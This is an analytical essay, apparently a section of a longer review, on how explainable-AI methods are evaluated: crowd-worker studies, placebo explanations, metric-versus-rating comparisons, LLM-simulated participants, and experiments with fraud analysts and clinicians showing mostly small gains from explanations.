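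Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies published between 2012 and mid-2022. In 152 of them (69.1%), the only participants were lay people. Of these 152 papers, 107 did not indicate that researchers had asked about technical background, so some participants may have been programmers. About one study in ten included domain experts. Yet 68.2% of the papers contained at least one conclusion about people or users in general, such as "People prefer item-centric but not user-centric or socio-centric explanations." Researchers gave no reason for their sample size in 88.2% of the papers.

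The 68.2% partly reflects a strict coding rule. One broad sentence put a paper in this group, even if the researchers qualified it elsewhere, and a sentence could count as broad just for using the present tense ("users prefer" rather than "users preferred"). Many of these researchers would probably accept that their results apply only to the sort of people they tested. But someone choosing an explanation tool for a hospital may read only the abstract and miss any qualification made later in the paper.

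User studies of explanations are also limited by nationality. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman reviewed more than 200 of these studies and found that most sampled only Western populations. They cite psychological evidence that people in Western, mostly individualist countries often explain things differently from people elsewhere. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) adds that researchers tend to reuse questionable study designs and that the results are hard to compare. Researchers therefore need to learn which stand-ins mislead them, not just run more studies of the same kind. Several experiments have tested this directly.

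### Guessing the AI's answer and making your own decision

In a common simplified task called forward simulation, people see an explanation and predict what the model will do. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared forward simulation with a decision task. Both experiments used crowd workers and the same 24 photographs of meals, so they differed mainly in the task.

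In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw how much fat each meal contained and guessed whether the AI would estimate it to be above a given percentage. In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation. The AI was simulated and was wrong on a quarter of the meals. Its explanations showed four similar plates in one half of the session and listed the ingredients it had recognised in the other.

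| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the food |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI that showed similar plates | 62% | 37% |
| Trusted that AI more | 58% | 35% |
| Correct answers when the AI made a mistake, with similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI made a mistake, with ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

People's preference reversed when the task changed. The prediction task results also didn't show that similar plates would help people overrule a mistaken AI. When people judged the food themselves, most preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, even though they caught fewer mistakes with them than with similar plates. Relying only on people's opinions would have led anyone worried about overreliance to choose the wrong explanation.

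How much this matters depends on how often the AI is right. When it was right, people were correct 78% of the time with similar plates and 81% with ingredient lists, not a significant difference. Combined with the rates for when the AI was wrong, these give overall accuracies of 74% and 73% for an AI that is right three quarters of the time. If the same rates held for an AI that was right only half the time, people would be about 6 percentage points more accurate with similar plates.

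Buçinca and colleagues suspect that attention explains the reversal. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can judge a meal after only glancing at the recommendation. In a further study, 11 people thought aloud while judging the food. Eight preferred similar plates, as in the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them look at the explanations more carefully. Thinking aloud is a standard way to study how people use software, but it may make participants behave less like real users.

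The researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results. But even the decision task was artificial, because the participants were paid to look at photographs and weren't choosing what to eat.

### Satisfied and no better at chess

Another way to check ratings is to include placebo explanations. If people rate a placebo as highly as a useful explanation, their ratings don't show which is useful. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tried this with chess puzzles. Crowd workers practised on up to ten puzzles, and whenever they chose a wrong move, a computer recommended the right one. One group got no explanation, another got a placebo such as "This move is the most advantageous," and the third got an explanation they could use again, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then attempted up to five puzzles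 without help.

Scores on each puzzle depended on speed and the number of moves:

score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

People who had received useful explanations averaged 0.129 on the test, the score for a solution in the minimum two moves and 30 seconds. The placebo group averaged 0.102, equivalent to two moves in 48 seconds. This difference was statistically significant, but among the 96 people who answered the survey, the groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in how well they thought the AI explained its moves.

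People given useful explanations did not do significantly better than those given none, who averaged 0.110. The placebo group did best in practice and worst in the test, so its explanations may have given people confidence without teaching them anything. The group with no explanations was about as satisfied as the others, although the abstract presents the study as evidence that almost any explanation makes people more satisfied. Shymanski and colleagues acknowledge this result in their discussion and suspect that the messages annoyed people by briefly blurring the rest of the screen.

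The evidence is fairly weak. The researchers discarded about 44% of the test attempts, in roughly equal shares from each group, because people had run out of time or tried moves until one worked. The remaining 208 attempts came from only 70 people, and the researchers appear to have treated each attempt as independent. With about 30 people in each group, the survey could also have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction. But the design is good and easy to copy. By adding a placebo group, a team can test whether people rate its useful explanations higher than empty ones.

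### What automatic metrics predict

Researchers who propose a way of generating counterfactuals usually score it with formulas, such as how many inputs change (sparsity) or how much they change (proximity). Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven of these metrics with people's opinions in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* They generated counterfactuals for models that predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese someone is and whether a patient has heart disease. Then 167 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific rated 85 of the counterfactuals for qualities such as plausibility and detail. Each of the 85 got about 24 sets of ratings.

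Across all 85, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating, and the correlation was modest (0.31). The trust score compares the changed case's distance from training examples of its new class with its distance from other classes. The other correlations were all smaller than 0.1.

For mushrooms, several metrics had fairly strong negative correlations with the ratings, which Liedeker and colleagues interpret as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, most correlations were positive, which they interpret as a preference for fuller explanations. These interpretations assume that the researchers reversed their rating scale before calculating the correlations, since it ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no". Either way, the signs differ between the data sets, so a designer who relied on the mushroom results would probably have misjudged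 which obesity explanations people prefer.

Combining metrics helped little. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with several kinds of predictive model, and most predicted the ratings of new explanations less accurately than guessing the average rating. With 25 to 30 explanations per data set, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more, so a weaker relationship may exist. Disagreement among raters would also have lowered the correlations.

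Because the metrics and the ratings disagree, at least one of them must be a poor guide to what helps the user, but the disagreement doesn't show which. In the food experiment, people's ratings were a poor guide to which explanation helped them catch mistakes. Nobody in this study had to pick a mushroom or change a diet, so it didn't test whether the explanations helped with those decisions.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on the use of a metric because it measured what people could do. It varied faithfulness, the property that papers at machine learning conferences test most often. The researchers drew wavy lines, each with a small peak or a small valley hidden among random bumps of similar size. A simulated AI classified each line by this feature, and a heatmap showed roughly where the feature was. The researchers split 200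 people into four groups, for whom the highlighted area overlapped the true location by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice trials with feedback, each person predicted the AI's answer on 20 new lines.

| Overlap with the true location | Correct predictions (chance is 50%) | People who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
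| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People in this experiment got almost no benefit when a method's score rose from 55% to 70%, although a developer could report that as a large improvement in faithfulness. Going from 70% to 85% helped. It is unclear whether going from 85% to 100% helped, because the difference of 6.6 percentage points has a 95% interval from −1.7 to 14.8. Even with perfect heatmaps, many people stayed near chance while others did very well.

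People's ratings of the explanations matched their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. This makes ratings hard to rely on, because someone using a real model usually can't tell whether an explanation is correct.

There was no real AI, and nobody has prior knowledge of wavy lines, so the researchers could set faithfulness precisely. Earlier studies that compared existing methods on photographs mostly found no clear link between faithfulness metrics and people's performance. Baer and colleagues note that those methods also differed in appearance and complexity, and that people can often recognise what is in a photograph without help. The new experiment avoids these problems, but it used prediction, the same kind of simplified task that misled researchers about the food explanations. It shows that faithfulness can affect understanding, but not whether it affects decisions.

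### Crowd workers as shoppers

Crowd workers may be good substitutes for online shoppers, since most of them probably shop online, though they are poor substitutes for cardiologists. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, designed explanations for shoppers who want to know why a model has labelled a review as fake. They first interviewed ten people about how they judge reviews. The interviewees looked for personal detail, a coherent story, believable emotion and a reason why the reviewer might be lying. The researchers wrote these cues into prompts so that a language model would explain the label in the same terms. Then 166 people on Prolific rated these explanations against a method that highlights influential words. They rated the written explanations higher for understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and how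 much they helped with the decision.

The participants match the intended users reasonably well, and the interviews are the kind of consultation that critics of the field recommend. The measure is the weak part, because ratings don't show whether shoppers became better at deciding which reviews to believe.

In Lai and Tan's experiment with fake hotel reviews, people without help barely beat chance. If the cues people rely on work that badly, an explanation built from them could make a wrong label as convincing as a right one, and high persuasiveness ratings would then be a bad sign. Naveed and colleagues say they aren't claiming their explanations are better in general. A follow-up could include some wrongly labelled reviews and count how often people overrule the label with each kind of explanation.

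### Language models as participants

Researchers have begun to use language models, which can complete a questionnaire in seconds, in place of human participants. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) was an early test, in which seven models took part in a published study of counterfactual and causal explanations. The models reproduced most of that study's conclusions, but some matched people's responses more closely than others.

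Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, ran a much larger test with 14 models and adaptations of five published studies to see whether the models would rank explanations in the same order as people had. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

| Original study | What the researchers compared | Average correlation over 14 models |
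|---|---|---|
| Film recommendations | Six ways of justifying a recommendation | 0.76 |
| Teaching people to predict blood alcohol | Counterfactual, causal or no explanation | 0.71 |
| Classifying people with an AI's advice | Similar examples, highlighted inputs or no advice | 0.67 |
| Healthcare professionals improving a model | Three dashboards | 0.57 |
| Advice after a refused loan | 200 plans requiring smaller or larger changes | 0.51 |

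The overall average correlation was 0.65, which is weaker than it sounds, partly because three of the studies had only three conditions. Three conditions can be ranked in only six ways, so, barring ties, the correlation must be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and a random order scores 0.5 or better half the time. A score of 0.5 means that two neighbouring conditions have been swapped. If those are the top two, the model has picked the wrong condition as best. The 14 models also don't provide independent confirmations, because they learned from much of the same text.

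For the loan result, Kenny and colleagues didn't have the original materials, so they used different data and instead measured whether models were less willing to carry out plans that required larger changes. A model that followed this rule rigidly would score 1, but real people followed it only moderately, so some of the highest scores may come from models that behave less like people.

Kenny and colleagues give a helpful condition for when a model will rank two explanations, A and B, correctly:

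|error for A − error for B| < |human score for A − human score for B|

A simulated user's error is the difference between the model's average score and the human average. In the teaching study, people scored 63.6% with counterfactuals and 61.4% with causal explanations. A model that scored 20 points too high with both would still rank counterfactuals first. If it scored 20 points too high with counterfactuals and 23 too high with causal explanations, the order would reverse, with 83.6% against 84.4%. Simulated users are therefore most reliable when one explanation is much better than another, and researchers need some human results to know whether it is.

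Capable models may have too much prior knowledge, the opposite problem from crowd workers. Kenny and colleagues replaced the blood-alcohol data with invented data because models had probably learned the formula in training. The models classified short biographies so well unaided that explanations had little room to help, so the researchers left that task out of their main results. Two recent Claude models ranked the three dashboards mostly in the wrong order, while the older and smaller GPT-4o mini got the order exactly right. Running a model more times doesn't fix such errors. With 100 runs, a model recovered about 93% of the pairwise rankings from its own full set of runs, but those rankings could still be consistently wrong about people.

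Models may also be worse at imitating some people than others. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who were asking an AI agent to carry out tasks, and concluded that the simulations were unreliable. Gröner and Chiou's smaller study of 30 people, *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), found hints of bias and a lack of depth in GPT-4o's imitation of them. Neither study tested explanations, but both give reason for caution about simulating loan applicants, and about the simulated auditor that Guo and colleagues used for sparse autoencoders.

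Most researchers who use the method make modest claims for it. *ConSim* (2025), which uses models to score explanations based on concepts, presents these scores as a way to decide which human studies are worth paying for. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), the model generates 50 imaginary participants with different backgrounds, and researchers read their reasoning to see whether they understood a question the same way. That seems a sensible use, and it doesn't require imaginary participants to make the same decisions as real ones. If several imaginary borrowers take "late payment" to include a payment one day late, for example, the researchers can reword the question before real borrowers see it.

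### When a stand-in is good enough

Buçinca and colleagues concede that testing every idea on realistic tasks would be expensive and might slow the field. Doshi-Velez and Kim make a similar point about the time of doctors and other experts. A team with twenty possible explanations can't ask busy professionals to try them all, so it needs some other way to choose among them.

Even a weak stand-in can help with this choice. Suppose the team scores all twenty explanations on a stand-in and tests the top four with real users. If the scores correlate at 0.5 with real usefulness, and both follow a bell curve, those four will on average be about 0.67 standard deviations more useful than a random choice. With a correlation of 0.1, the gain is only 0.13. But even at 0.5, the team would discard the most useful explanation nearly half the time, and a high score would be poor evidence that any particular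 finalist helps. So a stand-in can be good enough for choosing what to test next but much too weak to support a claim about users.

To support such a claim, researchers have to check the stand-in against the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method and, in each cell, how well people did. Researchers could look for patterns, such as tasks with the same time pressure favouring the same methods, and use them to predict which methods suit a new task. They warned that filling the table would be expensive, because each cell needs an experiment in a real application. A table of ten tasks and ten methods would need a hundred experiments.

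A lender could start with one row, giving loan officers six versions of the same decision task, including one with no explanation and one with a placebo, and running the same six through the cheaper stand-in test. A worthless stand-in would have a 1 in 6 chance of ranking three versions correctly, but only a 1 in 720 chance with six, although the lender would need enough officers to be confident of the true order. If the stand-in passed, its results would be reasonable evidence about similar explanations for the same decision. The lender should repeat the check from time to time, especially once developers start designing explanations to score well on the stand-in, because they may find ways to raise the score that don't help loan officers.

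How promising a stand-in is depends on the decision the intended user has to make. Baer and colleagues argue that if an explanation can't help people predict a model in a controlled setting, it is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. That is plausible for a loan officer, who has to judge when the model will go wrong. It is much less plausible for the applicant who learns that an income of 47.5 thousand would have been enough. She might be unable to predict how the lender treats other people and still know what to do. A better test with stand-ins would ask crowd workers to imagine themselves in her position, with her income and deadline, and choose between appealing, reapplying and trying another lender. They would face the same decision, although they wouldn't need the money as she does.

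## Whether explanations improve professionals' decisions

Some researchers have tested explanations on doctors, fraud analysts and other professionals doing tasks close to their real work. These studies specify both the user and the decision, so they should show a benefit if that is enough to make explanations useful.

### 106 experiments with people and AI

The broadest evidence mixes professionals with lay people. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Many experiments had several conditions, so the analysis includes 370 effect sizes. Each effect size (Hedges' g) is the difference between two average scores, divided by how much scores typically vary.

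People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). Neither explanations nor the type of participant made a significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide a task.

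The finding about explanations is less solid than the two averages. It compares conditions with and without explanations, which often came from different experiments with different tasks. Results also varied far more between experiments than chance would produce, so explanations could help in some jobs and hurt in others without affecting the average. Tests in the preprint *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) suggested publication bias in favour of studies in which AI helped people, so the 0.64 may be too high.

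Whether the people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. In one of the included papers, by Cabrera and colleagues, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, still below the AI alone. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, a judgment that explanations are supposed to help everyone else make.

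People may need to learn whether their answers were right before they can develop it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers. Only ten had conditions in which participants were told the correct answer after each case, and a typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases without practice. When people using AI got explanations but no feedback, they scored 0.31 below the better of the person or the AI working alone. When they got both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above that baseline, although the 95% interval includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48).

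This makes sense, because people can learn which explanations are a warning sign only if they find out which outputs were wrong. But only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback. None of the experiments varied the feedback, so those that provided it may have had better results for some other reason.

### Fraud analysts and the cost of a mistake

Two studies with the same three professional fraud analysts show how much a result can depend on the details of a task. The analysts reviewed orders from a large online retailer, whose model gives each order a risk score. The retailer automatically approves low-risk orders and rejects high-risk ones, and it sends most of the uncertain ones to analysts.

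Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, first showed the analysts only the details of each order, then added the model's score, and then an explanation listing the six inputs that contributed most to the score. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models made of decision trees. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. They lowered the share of fraudulent orders from half to the real rate of 15%, and let analysts pass an order to a senior colleague, as they do at work, instead of only approving or declining it.

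| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per order, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per order, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 60 | 76.6% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 45 | 82.2% | 51 | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50 | 83.2% | 58 | 11.6% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 | 80.9% | 66 | 10.0% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 46 | 81.9% | 67 | 9.7% |
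| With random inputs as the explanation | – | – | 82.7% | 56 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant inputs as the explanation | – | – | 81.2% | 62 | 9.7% |

In 2021, the score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to barely better than a coin toss. Explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy, although none of the three methods differed significantly from the score alone. Pooled, the three methods improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points over the score alone, with a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 15. In 2022, the score made the analysts both faster and more accurate, and adding explanations slowed them down again without significantly improving anything.

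The fraud rate explains only part of the change. An analyst who approves most orders will be much less accurate when half of them are fraudulent. If the 2021 analysts had made mistakes at the same rates but only 15% of orders had been fraudulent, they would have been about 77% accurate with the details alone, almost exactly the 2022 figure. With the score, they would have been only 72% accurate, compared with 82% in 2022. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the difference to the design of the experiments. Chance could also have contributed, because the 2021 result with the score alone comes from just 200 orders.

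Amarasinghe and colleagues also changed how they scored decisions, because accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad:

revenue lost = cost of the analysts' mistakes / revenue if every decision were correct

Under the study's assumptions, approving a legitimate order for $100 is worth $400, because a satisfied customer is likely to buy again. Blocking it costs $80, since the customer may pay another way but may also leave for good. Approving a fraudulent order costs $300. Suppose 15 of 100 orders of this size are fraudulent. An analyst who approves all of them is 85% accurate, which is better than the real analysts did in any condition, but loses $4,500 of a possible $34,000, or 13%. An analyst who stops 10 of the frauds but also blocks 20 legitimate orders is only 75% accurate, but loses $3,100, or 9%.

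In 2022, LIME had the highest accuracy of any condition but also the greatest loss of revenue. Neither result differed significantly from that of the score alone, but a company that looked only at accuracy might have chosen the explanation that lost it the most money.

Placebo explanations worked about as well as real ones. One set listed inputs at random, and another listed irrelevant details such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address. The analysts could tell something was wrong, since they rated this information much lower, but their decisions were no worse. They said they were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with only the score.

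The 2022 study's results don't rule out that explanations did harm. The analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and about 39% with the real explanations. With only about 75 frauds in each condition, the 95% interval for this difference runs from about 3 points better with explanations to 23 points worse. The order of the conditions is another weakness, because the analysts saw SHAP first and the placebos last, and by the end they may have learned to ignore explanations of any kind.

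### Clinicians with good and bad models

In medicine, the results are mixed. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counts 13 studies that measured whether explanations improved performance with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse. The count doesn't show how large the effects were, and some of the six studies that found no effect may have been too small to detect one.

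Three experiments with clinicians give a better idea of the size.

| Who took part, and the task | Accuracy with AI | Accuracy with AI and explanation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 457 hospital clinicians diagnosing breathing failure, with a standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% | 1.5 |
| The same clinicians, with a deliberately biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% | 2.3 (not significant) |
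| 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain MRIs | 87.7% | 88.5% | 0.8 (not significant) |
| 76 dermatologists diagnosing melanoma | 79.9% | 82.7% | 2.8 (significant) |

The first two rows come from a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. Doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, together with chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. The researchers then showed everyone a mix of reasonable and biased AI predictions. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations. According to Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these were heatmaps of the areas of the X-ray that the model relied on. One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia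 to patients aged 80 or over.

The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Clinicians who ignored them would have stayed at 73%, so an explanation that exposed the bias could have prevented a lot of harm. The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have helped somewhat, but they clearly weren't a reliable safeguard. This is unsurprising for the model that relied on age, because a heatmap can show which parts of an image a model used, but not that it used them to detect signs of old age.

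*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed 51 studies and rated the neurosurgeons' study as one of only eight with a low risk of bias. The AI's predictions alone raised the neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. The neurosurgeons read the scans first without AI, then with its predictions, then with heatmaps too, so even the small final gain with heatmaps could be due to practice.

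The best result for explanations comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, where they raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy by 2.8 points. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often the dermatologists recognised melanomas and how often they recognised harmless lesions. The gain is modest but useful, especially because the comparison was with dermatologists who saw AI predictions without explanations, not with unaided dermatologists. Thirty-four of the dermatologists did better with explanations, but 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

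Decisions can improve on average even when people rely too much on the AI. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) describes this overreliance as the most common problem in experiments on AI-assisted decisions. Researchers can detect it only by including cases in which the AI is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the AI's advice was correct in every case, so explanations that merely persuaded people to agree with it would have helped just as much.

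There are hints that explanations can help when the AI makes mistakes. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Their confidence rose more after correct predictions and fell more after incorrect ones when they saw explanations. The differences were too uncertain to establish this benefit, however, and wrong predictions still misled some clinicians. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, mentions a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. It also found that clinicians sometimes relied too much on the AI when they were short of time or found an explanation very reassuring.

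A professional who follows a wrong output has not always made a mistake. Suppose two orders look identical, the model rates both as safe, and only one turns out to be fraudulent. An analyst who approves both has "overrelied" on the model once, although she had no way to know which order to stop. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) therefore favors asking whether people follow the AI when they should expect it to do better than they would. By this standard, clinicians who had seen only a few of a model's predictions might reasonably have trusted it, even though the patients would still have received the wrong diagnosis.

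### Why the gains are small

More faithful explanations may not improve people's decisions. LIME and SHAP can be unfaithful to complicated models, but Fok and Weld point out that studies comparing post-hoc explanations with readable models have found no significant difference in people's decisions. The fraud analysts also did as well with random inputs as with real attributions. If they weren't using the content of the explanations, making it more faithful wouldn't have helped them.

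Alternatively, there may have been little to gain from explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model and the analysts relied on the same signals. If so, the analysts could have learned little from an explanation of the score. They were still losing about 9% of the possible revenue, but nobody knows how much of that anyone could have saved using the information on the screen. This account may also fit the neurosurgeons, who were already doing well with the AI's predictions. It doesn't fit the biased models, where there were 11 points to recover.

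Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. Their clearest example is a maze. If an AI says that there is a way through, the user must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the user can check it in seconds. Even a poor AI can then be useful. Suppose it is right with probability a, the user alone is right with probability h, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the user can recognise every correct answer and works out the rest unaided, then

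accuracy together = a + (1 − a) × h

An AI that is right only 10% of the time would raise a user's accuracy from 80% to 82%, and one that is right 80% of the time would raise it to 96%.

Most explanations don't permit this kind of check. Someone who sees that the model relied on "stunned" and "engaging" to classify a film review as positive still has to read the review to find out whether the critic liked the film. Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier papers. In the five where they judged that people could verify the answer, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they did equally well without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, so the results could have influenced their decisions.

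A better test would be to predict a result in advance. Fok and Weld suggest one in which the user must find the nearest of a maze's three exits. They predict that showing the route to the exit the AI recommends won't help, because the user can't tell whether another exit is closer. Showing the shortest route to each exit should help.

Professionals often face questions that they can't answer from the information on the screen. For example, the list of inputs behind a fraud score can't show whether the cardholder placed the order. Senior analysts sometimes make a phone call to find out, but Amarasinghe and colleagues counted an extra ten minutes for each order passed to a senior analyst. In medicine, an explanation can sometimes reveal an obvious flaw, such as a lung-cancer model that relies on a mark outside the lung. But a model can also be wrong for a plausible reason. It can also be right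 for a bad reason, and a clinician who then rejects its answer makes things worse.

The dermatologists' results can fit this theory because Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree. The dermatologists could not confirm a melanoma just by looking, but if an explanation directs a dermatologist to a sign visible on the skin, she can check some of the evidence for the diagnosis.

### Help with the task instead of the model

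Explanations may also fail because professionals often need other information more than the reasons behind a model's output.

Conference organisers must find reviewers for each submitted paper. Software gives every possible reviewer an affinity score, based on how closely their past work resembles the paper, and a senior reviewer makes the final choice. In a survey by Thorn Jakobsen and Rogers (2022), *What Factors Should Paper-Reviewer Assignments Rely On?*, senior reviewers often complained of having too little information. They found links to reviewers' profiles, reviewers' own preferences and affinity scores most useful. Many weren't sure whether explanations of the scores would help, presumably because they had rarely seen any.

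*Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations for this kind of task, but with 271 crowd workers instead of senior reviewers, and news articles instead of scientific papers. Participants read a short news summary and had to decide which of three articles it came from. One group saw only the affinity scores. Other groups also saw words highlighted by SHAP, key sentences chosen by a general summarising tool, or highlights the researchers had designed for the task. These marked the sentences in each article that were most similar to the sentences in the summary, according to one of two measures.

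| What people saw on hard questions | Correct answers | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 46.6% | 42 |
| Scores and SHAP highlights | 35.2% | faster than scores only |
| Scores and key sentences | 36.7% | 49 |
| Scores and sentences similar in meaning to the summary | 58.6% | 33 |

SHAP lowered people's accuracy almost to the 33.3% expected from guessing. The highlights designed for the task made people faster and more accurate. In every group that saw highlights, most people said the highlights were helpful, including in groups where the highlights had reduced accuracy.

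One question was about a volcanic eruption in Chile. Only the correct article mentioned rising rivers, but SHAP did not clearly highlight that passage. SHAP can accurately show what raised the score and still omit the detail that distinguishes one article from another. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) concludes from this experiment and the fraud study that researchers should look beyond explanations of the model and develop information for particular tasks.

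The experiment supports that advice less strongly than its results appear to. Kim, Chen and colleagues added to the summary a detail that appeared only in the correct article, so that each question had one right answer. That detail favours any tool that matches sentences. Choosing a reviewer is less clear-cut, since several people may be suitable and no single sentence determines the choice.

The result also fits the theory of verification. A reader can immediately check a highlighted sentence about rising rivers against the summary. The highlights were both relevant to the task and easy to check, so the experiment can't show which property helped.

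The fraud analysts wanted something similar. In interviews after the 2022 study, they said the attributions had helped them see where to look, but they also wanted to know how the highlighted inputs related to their organisation's past decisions. They suggested rearranging the screen to make the relevant details more prominent.

### What naming the user achieved

Because Amarasinghe and colleagues knew who their users were, what those users had to decide and roughly what each mistake cost, they could see that LIME and SHAP weren't helping the analysts. A faithfulness score could not have shown this, and the analysts' own confidence suggested that the methods were helping.

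Jesus and colleagues studied the same three analysts making the same kind of decision, but the explanations looked more promising because the study used an artificial fraud rate and scored decisions without accounting for money. Naming the user was therefore not enough, which supports Hullman's advice to define the whole decision problem precisely.

There is less evidence that naming a user leads to better explanations. The fraud researchers tested general-purpose methods on analysts, so we can learn little from their results about how well explanations designed around the analysts' needs would have worked. The experiment on matching articles comes closer to testing that approach, and its result is encouraging, but its participants were crowd workers rather than professionals.

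### A trial that could separate the causes

Fraud review would suit a decisive trial because researchers can use past orders with known outcomes. They should first check that the analysts have enough room to improve, as Guo and colleagues recommend.

The researchers could then show every analyst the model's score and randomly assign each order to one of five conditions: no further help, a SHAP list, a placebo, the fraud rate among similar orders, or the customer's earlier orders, marking any the cardholder had confirmed. The placebo could be an explanation with the inputs and their contributions shuffled, like those that *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes giving to doctors. The fraud rate and the earlier orders are both relevant to the task, but only the earlier orders give the analyst something to compare with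 the order on the screen.

Half of the analysts would learn after each decision whether the order was fraudulent. The fraud rate would match the real-world rate, and the researchers would measure lost revenue, time spent, and how often analysts followed the score when it was wrong.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| SHAP beats the placebo with or without feedback | The content of explanations helps, and earlier studies missed it |
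| SHAP beats the placebo only with feedback | Professionals have to learn how to use explanations |
| The fraud rate and the earlier orders both help, and SHAP doesn't | Professionals need information about the task, not the model |
| Only the earlier orders help | Information has to be easy to check |
| Nothing helps, although there was much to gain | Professionals may need a different division of work with the AI |

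The trial would have to be much larger than the earlier ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of frauds caught, it would need about 2,600 decisions in each condition from analysts with feedback and the same number from analysts without it, or about 26,000 in total. Thirty analysts working at a minute per order could make them in roughly 14 hours each, though differences between analysts would raise the number of decisions needed. Hospitals couldn't rely on the fraud result, because a doctor looking at a scan may have nothing as easy to check as a customer's earlier orders. They could run a similar trial with past scans for which biopsies have confirmed the diagnosis.

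## Whether interpretability tools help those who build and audit models

Interpretability tools should be most likely to help developers and safety auditors, because they need to know about the model itself. A fraud analyst needs to know about the order on her screen, and learning about the model helps her only indirectly. Potts gives an early example of a tool that helped developers. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to show what an image classifier responds to and used it to find a state-of-the-art classifier for ImageNet.

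Developers and auditors can learn about a model without looking at its internals. They can question it, read the reasoning it writes out, change its instructions or train it further. An interpretability tool is worth the effort only if it does something these methods can't, or does the same thing better.

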